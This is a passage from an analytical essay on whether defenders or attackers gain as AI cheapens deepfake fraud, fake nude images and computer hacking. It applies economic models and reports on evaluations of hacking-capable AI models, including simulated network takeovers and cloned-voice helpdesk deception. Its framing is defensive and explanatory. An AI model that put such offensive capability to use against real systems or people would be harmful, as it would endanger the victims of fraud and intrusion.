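usable flaws. Suppose the program has ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the figure falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. Equal growth in spending helps the attacker first and the defender later. A similar pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion, in which small armies leave gaps along a border that larger ones can fill.

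They list four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- Full protection at any one point stops attacks there.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less spending, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at one point, and fails if it fails everywhere.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and similar deceptions to future work, but payments inside a company seem to meet the conditions. The employees who can send money are the points to protect, and a compulsory call-back rule can cover all of them. The rule's cost depends on the number of genuine payments, not the number of attacks.

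If 100 companies each spend $20,000 a year on these calls, and fraudsters spend $150,000 attacking just one of them, the companies spend about $13 for every dollar the fraudsters spend. If the fraudsters spend that much on each of the 100, the companies spend about 13 cents for every dollar. Defence therefore costs less relative to attack as attacks become more common.

Fake nudes don't meet the conditions that favour defenders. A platform that deletes a fake after two days can't undo the harm the picture has already caused at school, and no amount of spending can cover every forum and private chat where another version might appear.

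Another formula that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, for missile defence, fits the removal of fakes better. If an attacker fires A missiles and a ship fires D interceptors, each with a chance P of destroying its target, the number that get through is

A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

ignoring missiles that would have missed anyway. If both sides fire twice as many, the exponent stays the same and twice as many missiles get through. Now suppose that each copy of a fake nude gets one removal attempt, which works 70% of the time. With 100 copies, 30 stay online. With 1,000 copies and ten times as many attempts, 300 do. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to form a solid wall, so they expect growth in missile numbers to keep favouring the attacker. The same seems likely for fake nudes while anyone can make another for a few cents.

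### Who buys protection

Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that security problems are likely when the party that could protect a system isn't the one that suffers if it fails. He borrowed an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which a computer owner might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals using the machine to attack Amazon.

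The argument that markets protect banks and neglect private people builds on this rule:

1. People buy protection against losses that they would bear themselves.
2. They can buy it only if they have the money.
3. Banks often bear large losses and have large budgets, while most families and school pupils have no such budget.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that firms do more to stop fraud when they bear the losses. Banks scan calls to their own call centres, where they would bear the loss, but have no way to scan a scammer's call to a customer. British payment firms improved their controls when the law made them refund victims. Meta, which does not refund victims, banned suspected scammers only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud.

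Arup is a counterexample, because it had money and apparently bore the loss, but was still defrauded. Companies prepare only for losses that seem likely, and in January 2024 few had heard of deepfake meetings. More know about them now, partly because of the publicity Arup received.

Money isn't enough to get fakes removed either. Paris Hilton can afford a takedown firm, but only the websites can delete the pictures. Anderson's rule covers her case better than the argument about money, because it is based on who can prevent the harm.

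Varian suggested applying the same reasoning to attacks that flood a website with traffic from hijacked computers. He would charge the cost to the operators of the networks that the traffic comes from, who could then press their customers to install protection or include it in the subscription. The equivalent for scam ads would be to make platforms repay some of the victims' losses. An equivalent for fake nudes is harder to design, because a refund cannot restore what the victim has lost and the worst forums are beyond the reach of most courts.

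Making platforms liable also has a cost, because they would probably delete more lawful material, as they already do when they receive copyright notices.

Private individuals do get some protection without paying. Charities run StopNCII and the Revenge Porn Helpline, families can agree on a code word for free, and a bank that closes a mule account also protects the next victim, even if that person uses another bank. But most of this help is voluntary, and much of it depends on companies choosing to cooperate.

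Powerful parties can also push liability onto weaker ones. Anderson's example is digital-signature law, which moved the risk of a forged signature from the bank that relied on it to the person who had supposedly signed. Content Credentials could shift risk in a similar way if courts or insurers came to treat a trusted signature as proof that a picture was real. A fault like Nikon's could then leave the person in a faked photo to prove that the camera's record was wrong. That person would need the manufacturer's technical documents, and Anderson warns that official certification can make a court less willing to order their release.

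### Sellers who need the threat to last

Firms that sell verification earn more when people fear fakes, so one might suspect them of prolonging the problem. That suspicion is justified only if their income depends on fakes, they can influence how many fakes there are or how frightening fakes seem, and customers cannot tell that they are doing so.

Companies such as Reality Defender and Loti would have few customers without fakes. That doesn't mean they make fakes, just as locksmiths' dependence on burglary doesn't mean they burgle houses.

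Most verification firms have little influence over the number of fakes. The clearest exception is the team behind Undetectable AI and TruthScan, which sells to both attackers and defenders. Firms have much more influence over how much people fear fakes. Vendors publish alarming counts of attacks without giving the number of genuine calls or applicants for comparison, and other vendors repeat those counts.

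Large customers can judge detectors for themselves. A bank, for example, can test one on its own recordings. But they may not bother, because, according to Anderson, managers often buy products they know are second-rate from famous suppliers to protect their jobs if something goes wrong. A head of security who buys a well-known detector can defend the choice after a fraud, even if the detector missed it.

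Independent evaluation helps only if the evaluator works for the people who will rely on the product. The American government once tested security products that it planned to use itself. Under a later European scheme, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, and Anderson argues that this encouraged vendors to shop around for the most lenient one. A laboratory that relied on fees from detection vendors would face the same pressure to be lenient.

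Competition limits how far any one seller can exploit the threat. A firm that held back a better detector would lose customers to a rival that didn't. Free products such as Google's SynthID, SSL.com's basic certificates and StopNCII also limit prices. C2PA faces less competition because it alone controls its trust list.

There is also some evidence from the stock market. In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, announced a model that was unusually good at hacking. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), found that the shares of a number of security firms then fell sharply relative to the market. A greater threat benefits a security firm only if customers still need its product, and investors may have expected AI to make these firms' products obsolete or to help customers defend themselves without them.

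Nobody profits from the cheapest defences against fakes, such as a company's call-back rule or a family's code word. Vendors have no reason to recommend these in place of their own products, so the job of promoting them falls to police, regulators and banks that would otherwise owe refunds.

### The same question in computer hacking

AI has also made hacking cheaper. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack on a computer network costs $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April. With cheaper models it can cost as little as $50 to $100, though a weaker model presumably fails more often. They think the costs may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

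Anderson made a similar case in 2001. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. A defender with ten million hours finds 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and a 90% chance, but his own assumptions lead to the higher figure, which strengthens his point.)

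In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, Anderson's defender is near the start of the curve, where extra spending on both sides helps the attacker. AI could move defenders a long way along it. Anthropic tried to give them a head start by withholding its model Mythos Preview from general release, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave the model to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised them up to $100 million of free use. One of the flaws the model found, since fixed, had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

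These numbers do not measure how much of the gain came from the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from building working attacks that exploit them. For building attacks, it combined about 15 tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations published 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 level, but the partners had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked heavily with AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Curl may be near the end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where defenders have already found almost everything. The 10,000 flaws found elsewhere suggest that most software is far from that point.

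Garfinkel and Dafoe identify another possible benefit for defenders. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw soon becomes useless to the attacker if the defender has found it too. A defender who gets the tool first can fix those flaws before the attacker starts.

Some lessons from synthetic media also apply to software security. Making a fake nude identifiable does little good unless somebody deletes it. Similarly, Anthropic reported in June that the slow part of dealing with software flaws was no longer finding them but checking, reporting and fixing them. Incentives also fall short in a similar way. Aldasoro and colleagues note that a company that finds a flaw in shared software gets only part of the benefit, so companies may look for too few.

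### Where the comparison with hacking fails

The biggest difference is that a software maker can fix a flaw once for everybody. If Project Glasswing's partners had spent the full $100 million to find those 10,000 flaws, each would have cost $10,000 to find. In a program with 100 million users, that is a hundredth of a cent per user, not counting the cost of the fix. Loti's work for Keanu Reeves cost about 75 cents per takedown request, while a new picture from a nudifier costs about 31 cents. A defender who needs one request for each new picture therefore spends $2.42 for every dollar the attacker spends, and the ratio never improves, because deleting one picture doesn't prevent the next.

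A software patch protects only the people who install it, and hospitals and banks often run old systems that are hard to update. Publishing a patch can also show attackers where to look for the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. Even so, patching can bring the number of unprotected machines close to zero, which isn't possible for the number of fake pictures that someone could make of a person.

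Software defenders can also test whether a suspected flaw is real. An AI system that flags one can try to build an attack, and a working attack proves that the flaw exists. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. A detector that flags a voice as fake can't provide comparable proof, so the bank has to check outside the recording, by ringing the customer.

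Holding back a model makes sense only if defenders can do something useful with it in the meantime. Project Glasswing's partners used the months before wider release to find and fix flaws. Early access to a nudifier would not have helped school pupils in this way, because they would have had nothing to fix. The companies that make image generators could have kept them private for longer, but it is too late for that now that people run free models on their own computers.

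Even in hacking, the head start was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks after Mythos Preview, passed 71.4% of the hardest short hacking tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview did better on Epoch AI's wider set of tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Aldasoro and colleagues note that both models sometimes took over a whole simulated network.

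In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning from the Five Eyes cyber-security agencies as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities away from criminals. In October Anthropic offered its most capable models to security professionals who pass its checks, with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks.

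Hacking can also cause harm similar to that of a fake nude. If a hacker publishes stolen medical records or private photographs, fixing the flaw protects future victims but doesn't help the people whose secrets are already online. Like Paris Hilton, they have to find the copies and ask websites to remove them, and the websites may not reply.

Many hackers don't need a flaw in the software, because they can get a password by deceiving someone. For example, a caller might use a cloned voice to impersonate a company's finance director and ask the IT helpdesk for a new password. Software makers can't fix this with a patch, because the caller is deceiving a person. The helpdesk can use the same defence that would have saved Arup and ring the finance director back before it resets anything.
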